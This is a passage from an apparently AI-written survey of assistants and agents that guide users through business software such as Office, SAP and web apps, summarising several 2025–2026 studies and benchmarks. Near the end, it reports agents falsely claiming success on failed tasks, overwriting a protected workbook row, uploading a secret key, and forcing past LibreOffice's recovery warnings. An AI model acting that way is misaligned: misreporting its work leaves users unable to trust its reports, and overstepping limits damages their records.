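Exploring one Office application takes less than three hours of computer time and about 1.5 person-days of manual work, most of it on the list of controls to avoid. The graph works on any computer with the same build of the application, but a new version may need a new graph. If a company repeated all the manual work for four releases a year, it would spend six person-days a year on each application. The real figure should be lower, because the company could probably reuse much of the list.

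The steps for even a simple task can change from one software version to the next. *SKILL.nb* (2026) gives an example from GitLab, a web application where programmers store and share code. In version 15.7, the project page had no History button, so users had to click the number of commits (saved changes) to see a project's history. Versions 16.11 and 18.9 both have a History button, but in different places.

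Outdated routes through an app can be worse than none. In *REBASE*, Wu, Huang and Zhao (2026) recorded an agent's routes through nine Android apps and then updated the apps. The agent succeeded in 47.7% of its attempts without any recorded routes, but in only 37.6% with the old ones. With routes recorded on the new versions, it succeeded in about 93%.

The agent often did not detect that a route was out of date. In 62.2% of cases, a step broken by the update still led to a control the agent could use, and the agent typically took three more steps before detecting the problem. A person might notice sooner, unless the old label now belongs to a different function.

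Outdated instructions can also distract from a control in plain view. *ScienceCUA* (2026) describes an agent that followed a manual for version 1.6.1 of Celestia, an astronomy program, while using version 1.7.0. It searched several menus for an option that was no longer there, although the control it needed was visible on the toolbar from the start.

Repairing a graph can take less work than rebuilding it. When an app changes, Wu and colleagues' system replays the recorded routes on the new version and corrects the steps that fail. It could replay 86.7% of the routes in advance. The others depended on a login, a payment or the state of a particular device, which would be common obstacles in business software. A program that explores an accounting system by clicking also needs a test copy, because buttons such as Post and Delete change real records.

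*ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026), a system for web applications, repairs its graph during normal use. A language model names the operations a task needs, and a program fills in the steps between them. If a step fails, the agent works out the next move from the screen and corrects the graph for later tasks. An assistant that only gives instructions would have to learn of the failure from the user or by watching the screen.

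Zhong and colleagues calculate that exploring an application breaks even after 39 to 101 tasks, because their agent then needs fewer calls to the language model than one that reasons about every click. An assistant that answers a how-to question in one call can't save calls this way, so the benefit of its graph has to come from fewer wrong answers and time saved for users.

### Records, codes and process steps in SAP

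A navigation graph can show a clerk how to reach the purchase order form, but not that the order must exist before the clerk can record a delivery against it. Khan and Farea (2026), in *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes*, built a graph that records such rules. Their agent sends requests, known as calls, to services that let other programs read and create business records, instead of clicking through SAP's screens.

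Khan and Farea define an *invalid call* as one that uses a record type, key or code that does not exist. A key is the name of a field, and a code is one of the fixed values the field accepts. To create a standard purchase order, for example, the agent must send a PurchaseOrder record with the key PurchaseOrderType set to NB. If the agent sets it to NORMAL, the call is invalid.

The graph combines four kinds of information:

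- Published service descriptions list the record types, their fields and the connections between them. A program loads these automatically.
- Standard flow charts show the order of tasks in 14 business processes.
- 45 hand-written links connect tasks in the flow charts to the record types that they use.
- Hand-entered lists give the valid codes for some fields, because the published descriptions did not include them in machine-readable form.

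Suppose the agent has to order goods from supplier 4711 and then record their arrival. A vector search finds the record type PurchaseOrder, which a hand-written link connects to the task "create purchase order". The flow chart leads from this task to "post goods receipt", and another link leads from there to the record type MaterialDocumentHeader. A search might miss this record type because its name has little in common with the request. The agent receives the required keys, the valid codes and the sequence of tasks.

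#### How often the calls were invalid

In their main test of invalid calls, Khan and Farea used 56 requests that each implied a particular SAP code without naming it. They ran each request three times with Qwen3-Coder, an open language model with 30 billion parameters. A simulated SAP system checked the calls. They varied only the information the agent could retrieve.

| Information available to the agent | Runs that tried to create a record (of 168) | Of these, runs with an invalid call | Invented codes |
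|---|---|---|---|
| Names of services, record types and fields | 127 | 100 (79%) | 60 |
| The same names, plus code lists as plain text | 128 | 59 (46%) | 0 |
| Full specifications from the graph | 101 | 3 (3%) | 0 |

Without the lists, the agent often used a code that looked plausible or belonged elsewhere. It gave NB as the sales order type 19 times, although NB is a purchase order code. A plain list was enough to stop invented codes, but the agent still used keys that did not exist.

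The 3% is impressive, but the agent with the graph also attempted fewer records. In 45 of its 168 runs it only wrote a reply and made no calls, compared with 19 for the agent that had just the names. The graph still did much better when all 168 runs are counted. With it, the agent tried to create a record and made no invalid calls in 98 runs (58%), compared with 69 (41%) with the plain lists and 27 (16%) with the names alone.

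Khan and Farea attribute the drop from 46% to 3% to the graph's structured format. However, the agent with the graph also had more information, including which keys each record required and which parts belonged inside others. A plain-text description with the same details might have worked just as well, and would be easier to add to an assistant that already uses retrieval.

The simulated system checked calls against the same record descriptions and code lists that went into the graph, so the test shows that the agent mostly followed them, but not that they match any company's SAP system. The check would also accept a valid code that was wrong for the task. For example, UB is a real purchase-order type for moving stock within a company, so it would pass even if the user wanted a standard order. A clerk told to select NORMAL would find no such option in the form, but a clerk told to select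 UB would find it and might well choose it.

#### Completed tasks and the hand-written links

A second test used 81 multi-step requests, again with three runs each. The agent with the graph completed 38.7% of its runs, compared with 10.3% for the agent that had only names. This is partly because the agent with only names made no call to read or create a record in 173 of its 243 runs. The two agents made almost the same number of invalid calls, 25 and 26, although the one with the graph tried to create records more than twice as often.

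On an earlier set of 26 requests, the agent with the graph instead did worse, completing 19.2% compared with 29.5% for the agent without it, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.46). When the first search found the wrong record type, the graph led the agent further into the wrong process. Even when the researchers supplied the correct specifications, the agent with the graph completed only about a quarter of these tasks, so the language model's own mistakes also caused failures. Khan and Farea say the system is not ready for deployment.

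The hand-written links helped the search find record types for later steps. On 74 requests that described a business goal, the share of relevant record types among the top three results rose from 67.5% to 73.2%. Without the links, the share fell back to the level of ordinary vector search. The gain was not statistically significant after Khan and Farea corrected for running two tests. The same person also wrote both the links and the expected answers. The links probably did little to prevent invalid calls, because the keys and codes come from other parts of the graph.

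Khan and Farea also measured how long the links took to write. One of the two researchers rewrote 12 of the 45 from scratch in 205 minutes, which suggests the full set would take about two working days. A language model could do much of this work. It proposed 53 links, of which 42 were correct, and missed three. But 14 processes are a small part of what a large company does, and each additional process adds more work.

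### What the two graphs leave out

The Office graph records where the controls are, and the SAP graph records what a process requires. Written instructions for business software often need both:

| What the clerk needs to know | Office graph | SAP graph |
|---|---|---|
| Which menus and buttons lead to the form | Yes | No |
| Which task has to come first | No | Yes, for the processes it covers |
| Which codes a field accepts | Only if they appeared as options during exploration | Yes, if someone entered the list |
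| Whether this clerk has permission | No | No |
| How this company has changed the software | Only if the program explored the company's own version | Only if someone loaded the company's own descriptions |

To combine the two, someone would have to link the fields in SAP's records to the controls on its screens. The assistant could then give the tasks in the right order, with a computed route to each form and the codes it accepts.

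With either graph, an assistant could still send a clerk to a page that only an administrator can open. A program that explores with an administrator's account records routes that the clerk can't use, while one that explores with a clerk's account misses everything the clerk isn't allowed to see. Wang and colleagues explore PowerPoint once for each type of selected object and merge the results. A company could similarly explore its software once for each role, merge the results, and label every control with the roles that can see it. At three hours per role, ten roles would take 30 hours of computer time per release.

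Such labels would still miss permissions that depend on the data. For example, a clerk may be allowed to approve invoices only up to €5,000 but see the same Approve button on all of them. The SAP graph would also need a record of who may perform each task. Even with the labels and this record, the application would have to check each particular case.

A company's changes to its software cause different problems for the two graphs. Exploring the company's own test system would capture renamed menus and added fields, but the company would have to repeat this whenever it changed its settings. For the SAP graph, a program could load the descriptions from the company's own services to pick up many of its added fields, but the code lists and the order of tasks would still need work. If the company requires a manager's approval before an order goes to the supplier, the standard flow chart may not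 include that step, and an assistant following the chart would leave it out.

The application already has much of this information. In van Dam's proposed architecture, it gives the assistant the actions available in the current view and those available everywhere. The assistant then doesn't have to explore the application from outside, but the software maker has to build in this support.

*The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (Kunkel and Doosthosseini, 2026) argues that applications in general should give assistants a structured description of their features and current state, limited by permissions. The paper's prototype, built into a chat program, includes a library of tutorials for users. The paper also sets out an agenda for measuring whether such access helps people.

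## Assistants that read the page on the user's screen

Someone has to prepare a navigation graph before the first question and update it when the software changes. An assistant can avoid much of this work by reading the page when the user asks a question. The page contains the labels in the user's version of the software, including any that the company has renamed, and the buttons that this user can see.

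A browser represents each web page as a tree of elements called the *document object model* (DOM). The DOM contains the exact text of most labels and usually records whether a button is disabled. A screenshot also captures icons, charts and layout, but a model has to recognise the controls in the image and can misread them. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* examined 40 open-source agents, of which 58% used only screenshots, 15% used only structural descriptions such as the DOM, and 27% used both.

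### How DOMSteer attaches help to the page

Hao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chat and Clicks*, present DOMSteer, an extension for the Chrome browser that places help on the page itself instead of in a chat panel. They first watched nine people use two unfamiliar web applications. One was DataVoyager, which draws charts from tables of data, and the other was TensorFlow Playground, which trains small neural networks. The participants got stuck 159 times:

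| Implicit question | Times |
|---|---|
| What is this? | 40 |
| Where is it? | 31 |
| How do I do this? | 25 |
| What should I do next? | 25 |
| Why did this happen? | 23 |
| Can the tool do this? | 15 |

Step-by-step instructions mainly answer the "where" and "how" questions, which made up about a third of the total. Some of the "can" questions were about things the software could not do. For example, several people wanted to calculate return on investment in DataVoyager, which does not support calculated fields.

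DOMSteer prepares itself the first time someone uses it on an application:

1. It searches the web for tutorials and official documentation. A language model summarises what the application is, which features it has, and what it does and does not support.
2. An ordinary program takes a screenshot and lists the elements on the page that a user can operate, with a number and position for each.
3. A language model uses the summary and the list to write a handbook of 120 help cases.

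This takes three to five minutes, and DOMSteer reuses the result in later sessions. Each case in the handbook has five fields. Here is one of Hao and colleagues' examples, slightly simplified:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Assistance | Add a search box next to the heading "Fields" |
| Type of change | Insert a control |
| Target | The heading "Fields" |
| Rationale | Users who cannot find a data field in a long list can type part of its name |
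| Configuration | A search box labelled "Search fields" that filters the list |

When the user describes a problem, DOMSteer works as follows:

1. It compares the description with the rationale of every case, using vectors. If the best match has a similarity above 0.5, it uses that case without calling a language model. Otherwise, a language model writes a new case, which DOMSteer adds to the handbook.
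2. For each target in the case, it picks the page element with the most similar description.
3. A ready-made script changes the page. It can add something, such as an explanatory note beside a button. It can also alter an element, for instance by highlighting it or replacing the label "+" with "Add Filter", or it can rearrange the page. The user can preview and undo the change.

Highlighting the right button spares users the search for a label, which many participants in Khurana and colleagues' experiment found difficult.

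When a user asks for something the software can't do, DOMSteer can sometimes add the missing feature. For example, TensorFlow Playground keeps no history of a user's settings, so DOMSteer can insert a panel that saves them. This would rarely work in business software. A new panel in the browser can't make an accounting system split a payment into two instalments, because the extension doesn't change the system's rules.

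### Tests of DOMSteer

Hao and colleagues tested the handbook on 101 of the problems they had observed, with GPT-5.4 scoring the help from 0 to 10. Cases from the handbook averaged 8.4. Help that a language model wrote afresh for each problem averaged 9.0 but took about 12 times as long. The published scoring prompt includes the user's problem, the application's name, the proposed help and a reference answer, but not the page, so the scores are weak evidence that DOMSteer attached the help to the right element.

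In a separate experiment, 12 people did four tasks with DOMSteer in one application and four with a chat assistant in the other. The chat assistant was part of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and could also read the page. Hao and colleagues then had Atlas's agent attempt all eight tasks by itself six times.

| Help | Tasks correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| DOMSteer | 100% | 182 seconds |
| Chat assistant | 91.7% | 242 seconds |
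| Agent working alone | 79.2% | Shorter than both |

People were significantly faster with DOMSteer than with the chat assistant (p = 0.016), although the test appears to treat all the tasks as independent when they came from only 12 people. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.16). Both assistants could read the page, so the experiment mainly compares two ways of presenting help and does not show whether reading the page prevents wrong instructions.

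One task was to find the most fuel-efficient car in a dataset. The chat assistant usually gave the sensible advice to sort the cars by miles per gallon, but participants struggled to find the small, unlabelled sort icon. Some compared only the cars visible without scrolling and chose the wrong one. In another task, some participants accepted a wrong answer because the assistant's long explanation seemed convincing.

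### When the page changes

DOMSteer's handbook describes each target in words instead of storing its address in the DOM. If a new release moves a button, the description should still match it. But if the release removes the button, DOMSteer picks the remaining element most similar to the description. Hao and colleagues describe no minimum similarity for this match, although they use one when choosing a case.

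Suppose a handbook case highlights the Payment Terms Code field, and the company then hides that field. DOMSteer might highlight the payment method field instead, and the clerk would have little reason to doubt it. Requiring a minimum similarity for a match would prevent some of these errors. Gerçel's prototype looks for an exact address, so it would be less likely to highlight a similar field.

The summary of the documentation can also go out of date. Hao and colleagues do not describe when DOMSteer should rebuild it, and they acknowledge that the preparation may be impractical for interfaces that vary a lot between sessions. An assistant could compare the elements on the page with its stored list and rebuild the summary when many of them differ, but this would miss changes in what a button does if its label stays the same.

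A page can also change within seconds, for example when the user opens a menu. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Guides That Cause Actions* that an outdated view makes a model less accurate. They used recorded web tasks with screenshots taken later, by revisiting each page's address. In 59% of steps, the address was the same as in the step before, so the screenshot might not show a menu the user had just opened or text the user had just typed. One model they had trained chose the right action in 37% of these steps, compared with 47% of the others. The affected steps may also have been harder for other reasons.

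When the user gets stuck, AskEase, the assistant for blind users, can take a new screenshot and check which keys the user pressed and what the screen reader announced. It then revises its answer without searching the documentation again. In the trial described earlier, the tasks that users completed only after such revisions needed 1.8 of them on average. Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who wants page numbers at the bottom left of a Word document. The screen reader announces the available styles only as numbered options, and AskEase's revised answer identifies the left-aligned one.

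### Choosing what to explain

An assistant that reads the page can also offer help before anyone asks. Many companies use *digital adoption platforms*, which display hints and walkthroughs on top of business applications. People usually write these guides by hand and have to revise them when the layout changes. Researchers from several universities and Techtouch, a maker of such platforms, built *GuideWeb* to test whether language models could write them.

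The researchers randomly selected websites from a list of popular domains and saved the main page of each. A language model proposed up to five elements per page that needed a guide and wrote a one-sentence guide for each, such as an instruction to choose "Login" to reach the sign-in page. People then checked and corrected the results, which left 996 pages with about 3,080 guides. The researchers used three quarters of the pages for training and the rest for testing.

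| Model | Elements marked | Marked elements that were in the reference | Share of the reference elements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,328 | 356 (15%) | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,402 | 384 (16%) | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,474 | 357 (14%) | 55% |
| GuideWeb Agent, trained for the task | 687 | 206 (30%) | 32% |

The three general models, all from 2025, marked more than nine elements per page, while the reference had fewer than three. GuideWeb Agent was more selective but missed about two thirds of the elements in the reference. Its F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, was 30.8%, compared with 25.2% for the best general model.

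The limit of five guides per page exaggerates the over-marking. Because 55% of the pages reached it, some elements counted as wrong might have been in the reference under a higher limit. Marking too many elements also differs from fabrication, since the elements exist even when, like a login button, they need no explanation. It can still clutter the page and hide the few hints that matter.

*GuideWeb* scores the text of its guides by overlap with reference wording and does not directly measure whether they are correct, so a guide that names the wrong button could still score fairly well. It covers only main pages and no multi-step tasks. More than half of its guides are about searching, navigating or logging in, whereas a purchasing clerk's difficult questions usually come up after login.

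Gan and colleagues' later dataset does cover longer tasks. It contains 541 tasks on six websites, including the administration pages of an online shop, with a written guide for every step. Three language models judged whether guides were useful:

| Source of the guide | Rated useful |
|---|---|
| Reference guides | 81.5% |
| A small model trained for the task | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% |

GPT-5.5 therefore wrote a useful next step less than half the time, even though it could see the page. The judges also saw the recorded correct action, so they may have marked down guides that described a different method that would also have worked.

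The researchers also gave the trained model guides to follow. It chose the right action 42% of the time with its own guide and 68% with the reference guide, but only 5.5% with a guide from a different step. When they reworded the reference guides to describe each control's function instead of naming its label, accuracy fell to 55%. This suggests that an assistant should copy the exact label from the page, though people might respond differently from a model.

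### Elements that are not on the screen

A model can also invent controls while looking at a screenshot. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, studied agents that operate phone apps from screenshots and sorted their hallucinations into eight categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Screen state | The agent starts the task while the page is still loading |
| Element existence | It tries to click a back arrow that is not there |
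| Element attribute | It taps a slider that it should drag |
| Element relation | It tries to click a three-dot icon but hits empty space |
| Instruction | Told to click the first slide, it tries to open the settings |
| Context | Its action does not match its own reasoning |
| Logic | It goes back to find meeting details, although they are not there |
| Fact | It mistakes Parinacota, a hamlet in Chile, for Paris |

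Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that can read images, described the nonexistent back arrow in the bottom-left corner. The agent had to return to the previous screen, and many apps have an arrow for this. In another case, an agent had to paste a web address it had copied earlier. It did not have the address, so it made one up from text on the current screen.

Jin and colleagues measured how often three agents hallucinated on requests that tend to cause errors, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. They then trained the agents on about 9,000 examples to describe the screen, relate it to the task, decide on an action, and check the action against their reasoning.

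| Agent | Responses with a hallucination | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5% | 21.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3% | 21.7% |

The models were small ones from 2025 and the requests were deliberately difficult, so rates should be lower in everyday use of current models. The figures also combine all eight categories, and only one of those is invented elements. The judging was imprecise too, since GUI-Owl's original rate was 39.0% with another judge instead of 54.5%.

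A program can use the DOM to reject invented elements, much as it can use an interface model, but it still can't determine whether a real element does what the user wants. *VenusBench-GD* (2025) reports that models often follow instructions that the screen contradicts instead of refusing them. In a Windows Copilot advertisement, one of the public incidents covered later, the assistant gave wrong advice even though it could see the screen.

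### What the current page cannot reveal

Jin and colleagues do not count an error as a hallucination if the agent lacked the information to avoid it. Such errors still matter for how-to questions, because the answer often depends on something outside the current page.

Controls behind unopened menus are the most common example. Some web applications keep closed menus hidden in the DOM, while others create the menu items only when the user opens the menu. A screenshot doesn't show the items in either case. A page may also extend beyond the screen. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* describes an agent that searched a table for a column called "topics", repeatedly concluded that nothing matched, and stopped. The column was there, but the agent would have had to scroll sideways to see it.

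This makes it risky to judge from the screen whether a request is possible. The feasibility check in *MEGA-GUI* receives only the instruction and an image of the current screen, so it can detect that a control is missing from that screen but not that the software lacks it. If an assistant used such a check for how-to questions, it might reject a possible request because the user had the wrong page open. A navigation graph can prevent this error because it includes menus the user hasn't opened.

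The page also shows little about what a click will do. If a clerk has an invoice open and wants to change the supplier's default payment terms, an assistant that sees only that page might direct the clerk to the terms on the invoice, which apply only to that invoice. Clicking a button to find out what it does is risky when it might post an invoice, so documentation is a safer source.

Finally, the software may hide features from the user's role. If only administrators can see a button, a clerk's page looks the same as if the button did not exist. The assistant might then call a task impossible when a colleague could do it. The DOM may show that an Approve button is disabled, but often does not show whether the user lacks permission, a field is empty or someone has already approved the invoice.

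An assistant that reads both the clerk's screen and the documentation can point out that a button mentioned in the help page is missing from the screen, instead of sending the clerk to look for it. The button may be missing because of the clerk's role or the company's settings, or the help page may be outdated. To find out which, the assistant needs the clerk's permissions and the company's settings from the application, or the clerk has to ask an administrator.

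## Guiding the user or doing the task: an experiment with Google Sheets and Figma

An agent finds and operates each control for the user, but gives the user less chance to stop before a wrong click than written instructions do. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared the two forms of help in Google Sheets and in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. Khurana also led the PowerPoint and Excel experiment described earlier.

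The researchers built two assistants. AutoCopilot tried to carry out the whole task from a typed request. GuidedCopilot gave step-by-step instructions with pictures of the buttons, and automated only small steps such as sorting data. Users started each automated step themselves, and could first correct the details the language model had extracted from their request.

Twenty people took part, and each did two tasks with each assistant. About half of them used spreadsheets often, but none had used Figma. One Sheets task was to find the five best-selling products, chart their sales by region and make the bars pink. The other was to highlight quantities above 40 in an inventory and fill in the product names from a second sheet. In Figma, one task was to design a web page with a login section and a display of products.

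| Measure | AutoCopilot | GuidedCopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion, Sheets | 35.0% | 88.5% |
| Task completion, Figma | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| Task accuracy, Sheets | 12.0% | 82.0% |
| Task accuracy, Figma | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Participants who finished, Sheets | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Participants who finished, Figma | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Task completion is again the share of steps completed, and task accuracy measures how well people applied the right features in the part they completed. All four differences were significant (p < 0.0001). The reported degrees of freedom again fit an unpaired test, but the choice of test makes little difference when the differences are this large. In Sheets, completion was at least 70% with GuidedCopilot and at most 50% with AutoCopilot.

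Participants made 192 trial-and-error attempts with AutoCopilot and 89 with GuidedCopilot. About three quarters of the attempts with AutoCopilot involved undoing something it had done wrong, such as colouring the whole sheet instead of the quantities above 40. With GuidedCopilot, only 15% of attempts corrected the automation, and more than half were adjustments such as resizing a shape. Six participants gave up on AutoCopilot entirely.

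### Who preferred automation

Six of the 20 participants, mostly men with a computer science background, preferred AutoCopilot because it seemed to save time. One of them said, "I just want to get the work done". They were comfortable repairing a page AutoCopilot generated in Figma, and found this easier than dealing with complex formulas in Sheets.

This may be because people can see most faults in a page layout at a glance, whereas a wrong formula may produce a believable number. In Sheets, 13 participants felt less in control with AutoCopilot because they could not check what it had done. The Sheets tasks are a better guide than the Figma tasks for accounting or purchasing, where most of the work involves records and numbers.

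### Why the gap was so large

AutoCopilot was a weak example of automation. It matched each request to one of a set of ready-made functions, and could fail when a request contained several goals, as both Sheets tasks did. Its prompt also required it to always attempt full automation. Khurana and colleagues accepted the resulting failures because they wanted AutoCopilot to resemble products of the time. But they cite only two threads on Microsoft's user forums as examples of products failing this way, and two threads can't show how often such failures occurred. The 35% is therefore a result for this prototype and weak evidence about the automation people could buy in 2024 or 2025.

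GuidedCopilot had several advantages besides its form of help. It used GPT-4o, while AutoCopilot used the older GPT-4 to interpret requests. The researchers also gave it images from the software's documentation and wrote functions for 25 repetitive tasks in each application. Two of these tasks, sorting data and creating charts, are among the three steps in the reference solution for the first Sheets task. A participant could probably have done much of that task by pressing GuidedCopilot's buttons, so the 88.5% does not reflect instructions alone.

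The researchers did not test the pictures, the instructions and the small automations separately. They also did not report how many of GuidedCopilot's instructions were correct. Participants may have done worse in Figma because the steps were wrong, because the program was new to them, or because designing a page is harder than sorting a table.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that, when automation often fails, people get more done if it comes in small pieces that they start themselves, with instructions to fall back on. Small failures are easier to identify and undo. This does not mean that instructions are better than automation that works.

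Some complaints about AutoCopilot would remain even if it made fewer mistakes. One participant wanted a simple page with a username and password, but AutoCopilot kept adding other things. A more capable agent could build a flawless page that still wasn't what the user had in mind. Learning is another reason to prefer guidance. Sixteen participants felt that GuidedCopilot helped them learn the steps better than AutoCopilot did.

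In a follow-up study, ten people tried two enhanced versions of GuidedCopilot in Photoshop. One played short clips showing where to click next, and the other skipped steps that the user had already completed. Participants liked both, but a researcher was secretly watching the screen and choosing what to show, so the study doesn't show that a program could track their progress reliably. One participant liked no longer having to check whether a step was complete, but this is convenient only if the guide detects progress correctly, which Gerçel's prototype did not always do.

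### What agents can do in 2026

Current agents would probably do much better than AutoCopilot on the Sheets tasks. OSWorld, the best-known test of agents that operate a computer, contains tasks in office programs, browsers and other desktop software that typically take a person about two minutes each. Epoch AI, a research group, interprets a near-perfect score as a sign that an agent can carry out simple, realistic tasks on a Linux computer. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the OSWorld tasks, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

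Longer tasks are still difficult. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent must follow the company's guideline, match receipts to bank charges, find personal details in an earlier claim, and respond to an email that arrives while it is working. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint, while full completion requires all of them.

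AutomationBench comes from Zapier, a company that connects business applications. Its agents work through programming interfaces instead of screens, in simulated versions of 47 applications. A task counts as completed only if the agent makes every required change and no forbidden ones.

| Test | Result in the first half of 2026 | Later result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, short tasks | 83.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 86.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
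| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 54.8% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 77.9% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| OSWorld 2.0, full completion | 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 41.7% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| AutomationBench | 9.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

The later OSWorld 2.0 results come from Steel.dev, which collects published scores and notes that Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for that run. These results are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but agents have clearly improved quickly. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a newer model, reports 51.4% on AutomationBench and a partial score of 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1.

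Companies choosing an agent should look at its full completion rate where it is available, because an agent can pass most checkpoints and still submit an expense claim with the wrong amount. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 77.9% of the checkpoints but left something wrong or unfinished in more than half of the tasks. The 72.6% mentioned earlier for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also a partial score.

#### A sales record with two lookalikes

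Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one task in detail. A salesperson reports that the company has closed the Meridian Corp deal, and asks the agent to mark it as won and notify the right team. To get this right, the agent has to do the following:

1. Choose the correct record from three deals, for Meridian Corp, Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation.
2. Convert €120,000 to dollars with the newest of two exchange rates in a spreadsheet.
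3. Find the customer's current category, which has changed from mid-market to enterprise.
4. Find an email that states which team to notify for each category.
5. Notice that the customer's parent company has an urgent support case open, which means that the support team needs a message as well.

None of these steps involves finding a button, so a clerk with perfect instructions for marking a deal as won could also choose the wrong Meridian.

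The best model for each department completed 68% of marketing tasks, 68% of operations tasks and 65% of finance tasks, but only 46% in customer support and 43% in human resources. These figures probably understate how well agents handle everyday requests, because Shepard and Salimans (2026) deliberately added misleading records and hard-to-find rules to *AutomationBench*. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%.

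#### Failures that look like successes

Agents often report success when they have failed, which is more worrying for business use. In April 2026, this happened in 72% of Claude Opus's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 90.1% of the tasks, so it falsely reported success on about 65% of all its tasks. Even if it reported every real success, only about 13% of its claims of success were true.

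Later models fail less often, but Zapier gives no newer figures for false reports of success. If Claude Fable 5.2 still reported success on 72% of the tasks it failed, it would falsely report success on about 35% of all its tasks, and about 60% of its claims of success would be true. Users could not rely on such reports for tasks this difficult.

Agents can also cause damage while doing a task. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent had to add approved purchases to a workbook while new chat messages changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one colleague's approval. In another task, an agent uploaded a project without noticing that one of its files contained a secret access key.

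The agents rarely dealt with their own mistakes. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of their activity. When they ran into an obstacle, they sometimes forced their way past it instead of asking for help. One agent repeatedly shut down the office program LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

### Who can catch the mistake

A user who is being guided through a task can catch a wrong instruction before it changes anything, a check that is missing when an agent works unsupervised. For example, the user may notice that the page shows a different supplier, or know that the company never pays invoices before a manager has approved them.

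How much this protects the records depends on which errors people notice. The PowerPoint and Excel experiment suggests that people often follow wrong steps or blame themselves for them. They are most likely to notice when an instruction names a button that doesn't exist, but that error can't change a record because there is nothing to press. The harmful instructions name a real control that has the wrong effect, and these are the hardest to spot.

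Suppose an assistant and an agent each get ten of 100 tasks wrong. In four, they choose a control that doesn't exist, and in the other six, a real control that does the wrong thing. The assistant's users get stuck on the first four without changing anything. If they notice two of the other six errors in time, they make four wrong changes. An unsupervised agent makes all six, and perhaps more if it replaces a missing control with a similar one.

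Guidance is safer in this example, but an agent would be just as safe if it made a third fewer harmful mistakes. It might well do so, because it sees each page before it acts, whereas an assistant often has to describe pages that the user hasn't opened yet. Users also make their own mistakes, such as skipping a step or typing 300 instead of 30.

People who follow instructions usually know which records they changed, while people who use an agent may have only its report of what it did. In Hao and colleagues' tests, people guided by DOMSteer also made fewer mistakes than an agent working alone.

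#### When each form of help is safer

An agent is a reasonable choice when the request is simple and explicit, the result is easy to check, and the user can undo it. Changing one supplier's payment terms from 14 to 30 days meets these conditions. So does making the same change for 200 suppliers, where a person following instructions would probably make a mistake. But if the agent has misunderstood the request, it will repeat the error 200 times, so the clerk should check the first few changes before letting it continue.

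Guiding the user is safer than doing the task for them when a mistake would be hard to reverse and the user knows enough to recognise one. Participants in the experiment relied heavily on the undo command in Sheets and Figma, but a clerk can't undo an email to a supplier or a completed bank transfer in the same way. Guidance also suits tasks that depend on information the software doesn't contain, such as an exception that a manager agreed to by phone.

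When a novice has an irreversible task, neither guiding them nor doing the task for them is safe by itself, because they may follow a wrong instruction as readily as an agent would carry out a wrong action. A colleague's approval or a trial run in a test copy would protect them better.

An agent can also prepare a change and leave the final decision to the user. It could open the supplier's card, fill in the new terms and let the clerk press Save. Before the clerk saves, the application, rather than the language model, should list what will change. If the agent had edited the 14-day code instead of the supplier's card, a message that the change would affect 212 suppliers would alert even an inexperienced clerk. A clerk who followed written instructions to the same page would see such a warning only if the application displayed one.

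## Suggestions checked by support staff: a field study at a business software company

Someone who knows the software can also check an assistant's instructions before the user sees them. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a company whose support staff did this while answering customers' questions by chat. The company sells business software to small and medium-sized firms in the United States. Half of the chats are about payroll and taxes or account access. A chat takes about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what is wrong.

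The company gave some of its staff a tool built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The tool followed each chat, suggested replies, and linked to internal technical documentation. Customers saw a suggestion only if a staff member sent it, with or without changes. The developers had trained the tool on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. It made no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic, which is a simple form of abstention.

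The right reply often depended on details from earlier in the chat. In a 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of a customer who can't track employees' hours during business trips. If the customer has the premium edition, the feature should work, so staff need to find the fault. The standard edition doesn't include it, so the customer has to upgrade.

### A staggered introduction

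The company piloted the tool with about 50 people in August 2020 and introduced it mainly that autumn and winter. Staff first had to attend a three-hour session, and only two people ran these sessions. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait. As a result, people doing the same job received the tool in different months. In October 2020, an average of 5% of a team had it, and by January 2021 about 70% did.

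The data cover 5,172 staff and about three million chats. Of these staff, 1,636 used the tool at some point. Comparing their work before and after would be misleading, because people improve with experience and some months bring harder questions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares each person's change with the change among colleagues who did not have the tool yet:

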